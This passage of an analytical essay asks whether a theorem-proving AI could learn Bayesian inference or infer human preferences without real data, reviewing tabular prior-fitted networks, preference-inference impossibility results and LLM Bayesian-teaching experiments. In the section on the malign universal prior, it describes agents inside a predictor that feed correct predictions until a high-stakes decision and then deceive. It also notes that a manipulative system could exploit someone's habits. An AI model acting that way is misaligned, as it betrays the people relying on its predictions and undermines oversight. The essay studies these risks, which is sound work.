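TabICLv2 is the clearest case of a network that learned only from invented data. Qu and colleagues describe its training data as "entirely synthetic". Without tuning, it outperformed RealTabPFN-2.5, a model fine-tuned on real tables, on both TabArena and a second benchmark of 300 datasets. Training on real data was therefore not necessary for the best results at the time. TabPFN-3.5 also learns from a synthetic prior, and Jäger and colleagues say its slower "Thinking" mode, which raises its rating to 1910, adds no real data.

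Real data can still help. Qu and colleagues cite evidence that further training on real tables improved TabPFN v2, and that another network, TabDPT, performed competitively after large-scale training on real tables. When they gave models only 16 labeled rows, fewer than TabICLv2 had ever received in training, RealTabPFN-2.5 came first and TabICLv2 second. Training on real tables should matter most in this case, because with so few rows the forecast depends heavily on the prior.

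TabICLv2 also beat two language models in this test, including Claude Opus 4.6, which has far more knowledge of the world. That knowledge is of limited use when a task consists mostly of finding a pattern in numbers, and practice in inference seems to help more.

### What the designers put into the prior

However, people who know a lot about real tables wrote the programs that invent the datasets. Qu and colleagues' program works roughly as follows:

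1. Choose the number of rows, columns and categories.
2. Draw a random graph of up to 32 nodes, with arrows from causes to effects.
3. Put random values at the nodes that have no causes, and compute every other node as a random function of its causes. There are eight types of function, including straight lines, smooth curves, decision trees and small neural networks.
4. Read the columns and the label off randomly chosen nodes. The rest of the information at each node stays out of the table, so it acts as noise.
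5. Discard datasets in which the columns can't help to predict the label, or in which a simple method based on decision trees does no better than a constant guess.

The last step removes about 35% of the classification datasets and 25% of the regression datasets, in which the label is a number. It directly contradicts the uniform prior in the no-free-lunch theorem, under which nothing can be learned. Qu and colleagues also made more specific choices. They had noticed that many columns in some real tables have the same number of categories, so they made this common in the invented ones. An earlier version of TabICL added functions based on decision trees, the type of method that had long done best on real tables.

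These choices have large effects. When Qu and colleagues trained their new architecture on the old TabICL prior, it did worse than the old TabICL. *TabAbax* (2026), which builds on TabICLv2, gained 228 Elo points on TabArena's regression datasets from a better prior alone. So the no-free-lunch theorem still applies. The networks do well on real tables partly because their designers chose assumptions that suit such tables.

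Benchmark results also influence the choice of prior. After earlier networks did poorly on tables with many categories and on new groups, Jäger and colleagues changed their prior to generate more realistic tables of these kinds. Qu and colleagues say they designed theirs "mostly without experimental feedback", partly to avoid fitting it too closely to their test data, but they compared training runs on 60 real datasets that the developers of TabPFN v2 had also used. Müller, Reuter and colleagues argue that test data cannot leak into training when the training data is synthetic. That is true of individual rows, but designers who adjust a prior in response to test results let some information about the test data into training.

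The prior needn't contain much information about real data. Picking the best of 1,000 candidate priors by their scores on real tables conveys at most 10 bits about those tables, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A designer's general experience probably adds more, but most of the information still concerns the form of real data, for example that columns have common causes and that effects are often smooth. A network trained on this prior has no information about which symptoms go with which disease.

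Some priors contain facts about the world. Müller, Reuter and colleagues describe a prior for time-series forecasting that includes weekly and yearly cycles. The seven-day week is a human convention, and the year is the time the earth takes to go around the sun. A network could learn both from synthetic data that contains no real measurements.

This is mildly reassuring about an ignorant prover, because its developers would have no reason to adjust its training until it predicted real tables well. Any inference machinery it gained would probably make assumptions that suit real tables less well than TabICLv2's do.

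### How close the forecasts come to exact inference

High scores on real tables don't prove that a network is doing Bayesian inference, because a collection of useful tricks might score just as well. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, tested this more directly. They distinguish three kinds of error, which the weather example can illustrate:

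- Context error: a few days of records leave even an exact Bayesian forecaster unsure of the town's probabilities.
- Prior error: the prior may not suit the town.
- Amortization error: the network may fail to give the forecast that follows from the prior and the data.

Only amortization error shows whether the network has learned Bayesian inference. To measure it, Hülskamp and colleagues needed a prior that was realistic but simple enough to allow nearly exact forecasts. They kept the invented columns of the TabICL prior and generated the labels with small random neural networks, each with two layers of 16 units. For these forecasts, they ran 24 separate chains of Markov chain Monte Carlo on each dataset, a slow method that samples possible explanations in proportion to their posterior probability.

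A network trained on this prior performed almost as well as the reference. The gap was larger for dataset sizes that were rare in training. This is expected from the derivation, because errors on rare cases contribute little to the loss.

Nobody can calculate the exact Bayesian forecasts for the full TabICL prior, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks that differed only in their random starting weights and their invented data. If the networks had all learned those forecasts, they would agree on any dataset the prior can produce. Small versions of TabICLv2 disagreed on the most probable label for several percent of the rows in real tables. Beyond about 10,000 training datasets, more data reduced the disagreement only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Some of the disagreement may come from real tables that the prior can't produce, but the pattern was the same on invented tables.

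Averaging eight full-size networks gave better forecasts than the average single network on all 51 TabArena datasets. Independent training runs therefore make partly different mistakes, and these are concentrated in a small share of cases that are probably rare under the prior. Such mistakes limit what a network like this could do in an unfamiliar environment, but there is good evidence that these networks closely approximate Bayesian inference in ordinary cases.

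### From prediction to causes

An agent that wanted to change the world would need to predict the effects of its actions, which correlations alone may not reveal. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) illustrates this with storks. European regions with more storks have higher birth rates, so a model can use storks to predict births, but importing storks would not raise the birth rate.

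A causal foundation model is a prior-data fitted network that learns to estimate the effect of an intervention. Its training program generates an artificial system of causes and effects, then produces ordinary records from it, such as who received a drug and who recovered. The program can also set the treatment itself and calculate what would have happened. The network receives only the records and has to predict the result of the intervention. Training supplies millions of correct answers that real records can't provide directly, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

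Stith and colleagues report that these models match or outperform leading conventional methods. (Cresswell also worked on one of the three models in their comparison.) The networks still depend on assumptions that can't be learned from the records. The most important is that no hidden factor affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare, once the recorded characteristics are taken into account.

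Suppose 60 of 100 treated patients recover, and so do 60 of 100 untreated ones. If doctors assigned the treatment at random, the best estimate is that it has no effect. If they gave it to sicker patients, only 40 of whom would have recovered without it, the treatment raised their recovery rate by 20 percentage points. Both explanations fit the records equally well. A network whose prior gives each explanation a probability of 1/2 will estimate an average effect of 10 points for the treated patients, and a million more records with the same proportions won't change that estimate.

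If every invented system in training satisfies the assumption, the network will treat real records as if they satisfied it too. The designers have then put a bridge assumption into the weights, and users may not notice that they have accepted it.

### Why training on proofs is different

A network can therefore learn to make inferences without seeing real-world data if its training task is inference. The derivation requires this condition because it relies on a hidden label that the visible data leaves uncertain, and on a loss that penalizes the network for assigning that label the wrong probability.

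A prover's exercise, such as proving that Carnap's prior gives a probability of 3/4 to another one after two ones, contains the prior, the data and the answer. A prior-data fitted network receives only the two ones, and it can reduce its loss only by learning the prior from many examples and combining it with the data. Training never requires the network to state Bayes' theorem, and the network couldn't prove it.

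The derivation does apply to a prover that learns by predicting the text of proofs, with the proof so far in place of $D$ and the next symbol in place of the hidden label. The loss favours a Bayesian forecast of how the proof will continue, which may include inferring an author's habits from the start of a file. But the prior is a distribution over proofs, so if the training text contains nothing like a weather record, the loss doesn't constrain what the network would do with one. The network might still handle the record well, as networks that first learned formal derivations later handled English better, but the derivation doesn't predict such transfer.

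A value function like Minimo's is somewhat closer to these networks, because it has to predict whether a proof search will succeed. But every search follows the same rules of logic, while each invented dataset, like each random program, has its own rules.

The weather test compares three copies of a network, one trained on proofs about probability, one trained on algebra and one left untrained. A prior-data fitted network would be a useful fourth. The testers could make it by training another copy to predict the next letter in strings from thousands of invented towns, each with its own two probabilities. Its forecasts would show how well the architecture can do when it is trained to infer. If the copy trained on proofs about probability forecast nearly as well as the fourth copy, while the one trained on algebra did about as well as the untrained one, this would be strong evidence that the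 proofs had taught it to infer.

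## Inferring another agent's preferences

The invented datasets in the last section came from random causes and effects. A program could also invent agents who make choices, and a network could learn to infer each agent's preferences from those choices. In the formal theory, an agent is another source of data, and its preferences are the hidden part. But that theory has a problem that more data can't solve.

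### Planning in reverse

Planning goes from preferences to actions. Inverse planning uses Bayes' theorem to go from actions to preferences. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, and picks the one it prefers with probability 0.9. An observer who starts with even odds sees it pick A:

$$P(\text{prefers A} \mid \text{picks A}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

Inferring a preference uses the same calculation as inferring the weather. The preference is the hypothesis, the choice is the data, and the way the agent chooses determines the likelihood.

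Researchers often assume that way of choosing follows an exponential rule. If $u$ measures how much the agent values each option, then

$$P(\text{picks A from A and B}) = \frac{e^{\beta u(A)}}{e^{\beta u(A)} + e^{\beta u(B)}}$$

An agent with $\beta = 0$ picks at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ almost always picks the better option. This rule lets an observer predict choices it has never seen. If the agent picks A over B with odds of 9 to 1, and B over C with odds of 9 to 1, the rule gives odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, or a probability of about 0.99. A program that only counted past choices from each pair would have no basis for predicting the choice between A and C.

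Now suppose the agent tends to pick what it likes less, perhaps because it has misread the labels. The same choice of A then gives a probability of only 0.1 that it prefers A. If the observer doesn't know which kind of agent this is, and gives each kind a probability of 1/2, there are four hypotheses:

| Preference | Way of choosing | Prior | Chance of picking A | Posterior after A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
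| A | usually the better option | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| A | usually the worse option | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | usually the better option | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | usually the worse option | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The probability that the agent prefers A is still 1/2, and further choices won't change it. But the probability that the agent picks A next time has risen from 0.5 to 0.82, so the observer has learned a lot about what the agent will do.

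An observer who is 95% sure that the agent usually picks the better option does better. After seeing the agent choose A once, this observer assigns a probability of 0.86 to the agent preferring A. A long record with 90% A's brings this close to 0.95 but never above it, because the choices don't reduce the observer's 5% doubt that the agent usually picks the better option.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

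*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) extends this problem to agents in general. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A policy $\pi$ gives the action the agent actually takes in each situation. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the complete policy, so further observation can't help. The observer still has to split $\pi$ into $p$ and $R$.

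Any reward function is compatible with any policy, since a planner could ignore the rewards and follow that policy. An assistant that knows only the policy therefore can't rule out that it is working towards the wrong goal. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

This is a no-free-lunch result, and the usual remedy is a prior that favours short programs, like Solomonoff's. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this remedy fails:

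1. Take the simplest pair $(p, R)$ that produces $\pi$. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with a few extra instructions.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into a "degenerate" pair, one that reproduces the behaviour but explains nothing.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair of all.

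Consider a man who wants to lose weight but buys a doughnut every morning. The first three rows below are the degenerate pairs:

| Planner | Reward function |
| --- | --- |
| follows his policy, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing exactly what he does, 0 for anything else |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing exactly what he does, 0 for anything else |
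| pursues his goals but gives in to temptation | favours losing weight |
| the same planner with its input reversed | favours gaining weight |

An assistant that adopted the second row would make sure he kept buying doughnuts. The last row is the fourth with a minus sign on both parts, and the two signs cancel. A double negation takes very little code in any reasonable programming language, so a simplicity prior gives these two rows nearly equal weight, although they imply opposite advice.

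The common assumption of noisy rationality, the exponential rule with a positive $\beta$, excludes the last row, but it wrongly treats mistakes as random when real mistakes often repeat. If the man picks what he prefers with probability 0.9, independently each day, ten doughnuts in a row multiply the odds that he prefers doughnuts by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

### The replies

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, which would make a simplicity prior favour the wrong answers. They argue that a sensible pair has to specify exactly how irrational people are in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

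One critic on LessWrong replied that this doesn't follow. The sensible pair is complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program for that behaviour might combine goals with a planner. The critic added that the same argument would also rule out using simplicity to find physical laws, which physicists do. A complete history of the universe can be split into laws and initial conditions, and in one degenerate split the universe starts empty and the only law is a list of everything that happens.

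Defenders of the result answered that a sensible pair of reward function and planner also specifies which choices are mistakes, which the behaviour alone doesn't, and that this takes extra code. Whether it does depends on how brains work, which neither side could show. One commenter would be astonished if people's behaviour turned out to be driven by a reward function in their heads. If it isn't, even a perfect model of the brain would have no obvious line between goals and planning.

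The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because constructing it requires no finding about brains. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* acknowledges that physics has the same ambiguity, since two versions of general relativity can make identical predictions. The ambiguity is harmless in physics because physicists could use either version. But an assistant that has to act on someone's preferences would work against that person if it got the sign of those preferences wrong.

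People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. These assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone, and a prover trained only on formal mathematics would have no reason to share them.

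Armstrong and Mindermann's result offers little reassurance, because it is a serious problem for building a helpful assistant but hardly hinders building a manipulative one. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that people look for preferences in order to satisfy them, which is a different purpose from predicting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict every action perfectly. A manipulative system could learn that the man always buys the doughnut by the till, and exploit that, without working out whether he wants doughnuts.

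### Learning from what others believe

An agent's opinions are evidence too. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

Suppose the agent picks its preferred option with probability 0.9, and two observers start with even odds on whether it prefers A or B. One privately sees it pick A and the other sees it pick B, so they announce probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that it prefers A. Each can now work out what the other saw. The two observations cancel out, so both observers return to 1/2.

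The proof is short:

1. Let $M$ be the smallest event that is common knowledge between them. The first person's possible states of information divide $M$ into pieces, and her posterior is the same number $q_1$ on every piece.
2. Averaging over the pieces, the probability of the event given $M$ is also $q_1$.
3. The same argument for the second person gives $q_2$. Both calculated the same probability from the same prior, so $q_1 = q_2$.

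A "person" in this proof is only a way of dividing a set into pieces, so a prover could master this proof and many others about what agents know without any idea of what a person is.

The example depends heavily on the common prior. If the two observers had started at 0.9 and 0.1, the two choices would still have cancelled out, leaving them at 0.9 and 0.1. They could know each other's probabilities and disagree forever, and both would be coherent. Probability theory doesn't require people to share a prior, and a prover and its human readers probably wouldn't share one, because they learned from such different material. The example also assumes that each observer is honest and good at arithmetic. If the second one habitually announces the opposite of what he believes, his 0.1 means that he saw A. So interpreting testimony depends on assumptions about the speaker, just as interpreting choices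 does.

### Agents inside the universal prior

An argument that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made in 2016 suggests that a prover with no data about people would still have hypotheses about them, at least if it were an ideal predictor. Solomonoff's mixture gives weight to every program, and some short programs simulate entire universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, whose very simple rules for updating a grid of cells can produce very rich behaviour. Given enough space and time, such a universe could contain intelligent agents.

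Christiano imagines people who use the mixture to predict the bits from a camera and then make important economic decisions based on the predictions. The argument continues roughly as follows:

1. Agents in a simulated universe discover that their own physics is simple, and that people elsewhere may be using a universal prior.
2. They arrange for some easily described part of their universe to display a sequence of bits. The program "run this universe and read out that part" is then one of the hypotheses in the mixture.
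3. They display the correct bits for the camera for as long as accuracy is useful to them, which keeps the hypothesis alive.
4. When an important decision comes up, they display whatever bits would lead to the decision they want.

The convergence bound doesn't prevent this, because it limits the number of mistakes but not their timing, and one mistake at the right moment may be enough.

The weight of such a program depends on its length. The honest program has to specify our physics and the camera's place in it. If that takes 500 bits and the agents' program takes 480, the agents' program gets about a million times as much weight, while at 520 bits it gets about a millionth as much. Nobody knows the real figures. The agents might save bits by concentrating on the sequences that matter most to someone's decisions. Critics answer that an honest program could use the same shortcut. One reply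 is that "a sequence on which important decisions depend" probably takes more bits to define than a place where living things can write.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another objection, which is that the argument needs a gap between the power required to use the prior and the power required to understand it well enough to control it. One reply is that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem usually differ greatly in efficiency.

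Limited computing power is a more practical reason for doubt. Simulating a universe until it develops a civilization would take an enormous number of steps, so a prior that also penalized long running times would give these programs far less weight. A network with a few hundred million parameters can't run them. Simulated civilizations are therefore a remote danger to any real prover. But the first part of the argument is sound and doesn't depend on facts about our world. A hypothesis class that contains all programs also contains agents, including some that behave well until the stakes are high.

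### Teaching a language model to update

Experiments on inferring preferences have used language models. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model recommend flights to a simulated user. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. For each feature, the user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights, where guessing would score 33%.

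There are only 624 possible users, so a program called the Bayesian Assistant can do the Bayesian calculation exactly. It starts by treating all users as equally likely, and it got 58% right after one round and 81% after five. The language models did much worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the best of them, went from 45% to 58%. Human volunteers went from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step, or giving them 30 rounds instead of five, made no meaningful difference. These models are old, so the scores may understate what current ones can do.

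Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on ten sets of five rounds for each user. One version of each model learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. The other learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user really chose. Accuracy after the first and fifth rounds was:

| Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
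| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses than from correct answers, probably because the guesses are a less noisy training signal. In an early round, the evidence available to the model determines the assistant's guess but only partly predicts the user's real choice. Given enough data, training on the correct answers should also lead to Bayesian forecasts, according to the derivation for prior-data fitted networks. But there were only 31,200 rounds of training, a tiny fraction of what TabICLv2 received.

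The training also helped on tasks that the models had not practised. One involved hotels, described by distance, price, rating and amenities. The other used descriptions of real products from a simulated web shop, with users who wanted, for example, a machine-washable shirt. Accuracy in the final round was:

| Model | Hotels: original | Hotels: correct answers | Hotels: Bayesian | Shopping: original | Shopping: correct answers | Shopping: Bayesian |
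| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The hotel task is the flight task with different words, so the shopping result is stronger evidence of transfer. Models trained directly on the shopping task performed even better.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on the choices of 500 real people. The original models did surprisingly well in the first round but did not improve after that. Most people like cheap flights, and a model trained on a lot of human writing could predict this without learning anything about the individual. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant did improve from round to round, and they beat the Bayesian Assistant itself, which performs poorly with people whose choices contradict their stated preferences.

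### Looking for the beliefs inside

A model that imitates a Bayesian's recommendations might not keep track of any probabilities. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the models that Qiu and colleagues trained, concentrating on Gemma. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant made the same recommendation as the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. The Bayes-trained model's errors were also more reasonable, since it usually leaned towards the Assistant's second choice.

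Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that calculate a quantity from a network's internal activity. From about the fifteenth of the network's 42 layers onwards, the probes could recover an estimate of the user's preferences from both models. The Bayes-trained model's estimate was closer to the correct posterior.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. So Tsvilodub and colleagues overwrote part of the network's activity with the pattern typical of a different preference, such as a strong liking for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the answer-trained model 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the edits probably didn't work merely by disrupting the network. The edits had to cover eight layers and a run of more than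 30 tokens, since changing a single place did nothing.

They also had an ordinary program choose the best flight based on the probes' estimate of the user's preferences. This raised agreement with the Assistant by 2 percentage points, to 86%, for the Bayes-trained model and by 9 points, to 78%, for the answer-trained model. The answer-trained model therefore seems to contain information about the user that it doesn't fully use when choosing flights. This is a milder, real case of the problem in Wu's example, where two systems update a probability equally well but only one uses it.

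Putting the Bayes-trained model's patterns into the answer-trained model raised its score from 0.52 to 0.61, still well below the Bayes-trained model's 0.77. So the gap comes partly from the quality of the estimates and partly from how the networks use them.

### Choosing what to ask

An agent can learn someone's preferences by asking questions as well as by observing choices. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) built a Bayesian teacher that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain, the average reduction in its uncertainty. If answers are always reliable, this gain equals the entropy of the answer, so the best yes/no question is one where the teacher considers both answers equally likely.

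They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate this teacher on three tasks. In the first, the model has 18 questions to work out three hidden logic circuits. In the second, the only one that involves preferences, it asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends a film the user hasn't seen. The third is a word-guessing game with 40 possible words and feedback on each letter.

| Task and measure | Original model | Trained model | Teacher |
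| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuits: all three correct | 0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Films: recommended the user's favourite | 3.2% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Words: average number of guesses | 31.97 | 3.37 | 2.29 |

For these results, the model learned to write out the teacher's current beliefs before each action. When it learned to copy only the actions, it did just as well on circuits but recommended the best film only 8.5% of the time and needed 19.2 guesses per word. Its questions about films were reasonably informative. Applying exact Bayesian calculation to its transcripts recovered much of the teacher's success, so the model mainly failed at turning the answers into a recommendation.

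Li and colleagues then trained the model on two of the tasks and tested it on the third. It did no better than the original model in any of the three combinations, and in one it did worse. Training did transfer from flights to shopping, but those tasks had the same form, with a user who repeatedly picks from a list. Circuits, films and words share only the principle of asking whichever question reduces uncertainty most. A model can therefore behave in a nearly Bayesian way on two problems without improving on a third. Li and colleagues used only one small model and one training run per condition, so larger models may do better.

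### Knowing the theorem and using it

Bayes' theorem is in countless textbooks and web pages, so the original models in these experiments could almost certainly have stated it. Yet after five rounds of flights, four of the eight models that Qiu and colleagues tested had scores within two points of their scores after the first round. None of the experiments was designed to compare stating the theorem with applying it, and the models' ability to state it is an assumption, though a safe one.

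Qiu and colleagues found more direct evidence that models can report a user's preferences better than they use them. They had the simulated user ask the models questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and calculated recommendations from the answers. These were generally more accurate than the recommendations the models gave directly.

A prover's training consists almost entirely of stating results about probability, with little practice at updating on evidence. These experiments suggest that a model needs such practice to learn to update, and that a fairly small amount can be enough. Models that reason at length before answering might make up for a lack of practice by doing the calculation explicitly, but Qiu and colleagues leave open how such models would respond to the training method they used.

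Before they were trained on flights, all of these models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing what a price is, what "machine washable" means and roughly what people tend to want. The transfer to shopping would be impossible without that knowledge. The flight training added little to it, because the simulated users were as likely to want long, expensive flights as short, cheap ones. The training mostly gave the models a habit of updating. A prover that had somehow acquired the same habit from formal mathematics would be able to update but would lack any knowledge of what the options meant.

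A test for such a prover could leave out language. It should use more than two options, because a network can forecast a record of choices between only A and B by counting, as it could with a weather record. The test should record an invented agent's choices from some pairs and hold back one pair, such as A and C. If the record shows odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, a network that treats the choices as the result of stable preferences should give A a high probability against C, about 0.99 under the exponential rule. A network that only counts should stay at 1/2, because it has no record of choices between A and C.

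## What could be inferred from a falling apple, or from a stream of theorems

Even a system that infers very well can learn only what its observations give evidence about. LessWrong users have argued since 2008 about how much an ideal reasoner could infer from very few observations, and their main example is a webcam video of a falling apple. A theorem prover also receives a narrow stream of data, but its data are theorems instead of pictures.

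### The claim about the apple

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagines a perfect Bayesian reasoner watching a video of a falling apple. He claims that by the third frame it would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. It might need only one frame if that frame also showed how grass bends.

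Yudkowsky supports this with a story. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, and in a month and a half they deliver about 4.2 million bits. The bits form a grid in which neighbouring cells are alike. After years of work, physicists' two main theories are that the grid is a projection of a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton. A second grid arrives ten years later and fits only the projection theory. The third gives information about acceleration and leads to a major revision, while the fourth adds little. He argues that even this civilization uses its data very inefficiently compared with Solomonoff induction.

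He accepts that there are limits. On average, one more bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Redundant data carry no more information than their compressed version. And a bit gives no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds the reasoner considers possible.

The story only weakly supports the claim about the apple, because Yudkowsky invented data with a pattern that people could find. One commenter also objected that the physicists had grown up in a rich world and brought its mathematics and science with them. A mind that had only ever received the grids would find the inference much harder, and so would a prover.

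### Having a hypothesis and having reason to believe it

Solomonoff's mixture includes every computable hypothesis, so an ideal reasoner has general relativity, or a computable approximation to it, as a hypothesis before it sees the first frame. If the claim is only about which hypotheses the reasoner has, it is true, but the reasoner doesn't get any of them from watching the apple.

The frames give the reasoner a reason to believe general relativity only if they are more probable under it than under its rivals. At 30 frames per second, an apple released at the first frame has dropped 0.5 cm by the second and 2.2 cm by the third. General relativity's predictions for these distances differ from Newton's by something like one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom. The frames are therefore about equally probable under both theories, so by Bayes' theorem the odds stay where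 the prior put them. If the shortest program for general relativity is 50 bits longer than the shortest for Newton's theory, the odds against general relativity are about $10^{15}$ to 1 both before and after the video.

A summary from the LessWrong wiki, reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, makes the more modest claim that one or two frames would be enough to infer something like Galileo's law that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. Even that is slightly too few. Two positions give only an average speed, so without a clue such as motion blur, a third is needed to show that the speed is changing. Constant acceleration fits any three positions, so the fourth frame, when the apple should have dropped 4.9 cm, is the first that can test the law.

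### Rockets, hidden planets and tiny forces

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023, taking the claim to be about reasons for belief. titotal grants that the first few images would rule out an enormous number of possible worlds. For example, if the apple turns slightly between two images, markings near its middle shift more than those near its edge, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. But each new image soon adds less. Once the reasoner can predict the next image, a code for it would be very short, so seeing it provides almost no information.

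Many other explanations fit the fall. The camera might be in a rocket with its engine on, the floor might pull on everything with a fixed force, or things might speed up by nature until something stops them. Newton's explanation requires a body outside the picture that is about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as the apple and has its centre thousands of kilometres away. Under his law, gravity also weakens with distance, but by only about three parts in ten million over a metre of height near the ground.

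The rocket is an odd example to use against Yudkowsky. Nobody in a small closed room can distinguish a rocket's acceleration from gravity, and Einstein built general relativity on that fact. A reasoner that thought of the rocket would already have one of the theory's main ideas, though it would have no evidence for the rest.

The reply then asks whether a video of two apples could reveal that they attract each other. Suppose they have a mass of 0.1 kg each and their centres are 0.5 metres apart. Newton's law gives a force of

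$$F = \frac{6.67\times10^{-11} \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}$$

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of $2.7\times10^{-11}$ metres per second squared. This is roughly ten times the figure in titotal's post, and the error carries over to two other numbers:

| Quantity | titotal | Recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force on each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² N | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N |
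| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they meet, with no other forces | 5 days | about 30 hours |

Even with the correction, a webcam couldn't detect the attraction between the apples. A pixel covering half a millimetre would be nearly 400,000 times as wide as the distance each apple moves in ten seconds. (A falling apple would drop 490 metres in that time, ignoring air resistance.) By titotal's estimate, a light wind pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the attraction.

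However, titotal also argues that the video would count against Newton's theory, because the apples fall side by side and don't approach each other. This goes too far, because Newton's law predicts that they would approach each other too little for anyone to see. The video counts only against theories with a much stronger attraction.

Evidence for general relativity is even harder to get. Astronomers found it in Mercury's orbit, which departs from Newton's prediction by about 43 arcseconds per century, and in starlight that the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. In titotal's view, people discovered such laws by isolating one variable at a time with purpose-built instruments, and no amount of intelligence can replace those experiments. The post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor general relativity.

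### The best answers in the comments

One commenter questioned whether Newton's theory is simpler than Einstein's. To a mind that knew curved geometry as well as people know flat geometry, Einstein's equations might take about as many bits to specify as Newton's. They take much more work to solve, but Solomonoff's prior ignores running time. titotal agreed that general relativity was arguably the simplest theory for Einstein, who had Maxwell's equations and the experiments on the speed of light. But titotal added that the three frames don't supply either of these. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames.

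Others suggested studying the light instead of the fall. Shadows show where the light comes from, and water drops on the apple bend the light. A good enough theory of light might lead to Maxwell's equations and then to relativity. But a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, each the total light passing through one colour filter, and titotal doubts that anyone could recover a spectrum from them.

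A third answer is that somebody made the picture and showed it to the reasoner, so the laws of physics must allow for beings who make pictures of apples. This holds even if the picture is computer-generated, which makes it the best reply to titotal's trick. But to use this argument, the reasoner would have to work out which laws give rise to such beings, and that could take an enormous amount of computation.

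The most serious difficulty for Yudkowsky also came from a commenter. To explain pixels by gravity, a reasoner has to specify the law and also a camera, its position, a planet and an apple. These bridge assumptions probably take many more bits than the law does, and a simplicity prior penalizes every bit equally. Suppose the true law takes 1,000 bits and its link to the pixels takes a million. A false law of 5,000 bits with a link of 900,000 bits would start with the higher probability, because its total description is 96,000 bits shorter.

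Another commenter answered that a few megabytes of images might provide enough evidence to favor the true link, but that it could plausibly take a gigabyte of video. Nobody in the discussion measured how much useful information the frames contain. File size is a poor guide because much of the compressed data would be random noise from the camera's sensor.

People can also make the link for the machine, as Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson did at Cornell in 2009. Their program found conservation laws in the recorded motion of pendulums, but they gave it measured positions and speeds instead of video and designed it to look for conserved quantities.

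### What a prover observes

A prover's data are theorems instead of pixels. Theorems are true under any physics, so by Yudkowsky's rule their truth gives no information about physics. But worlds differ in which theorems somebody writes down and how, so those choices could give information.

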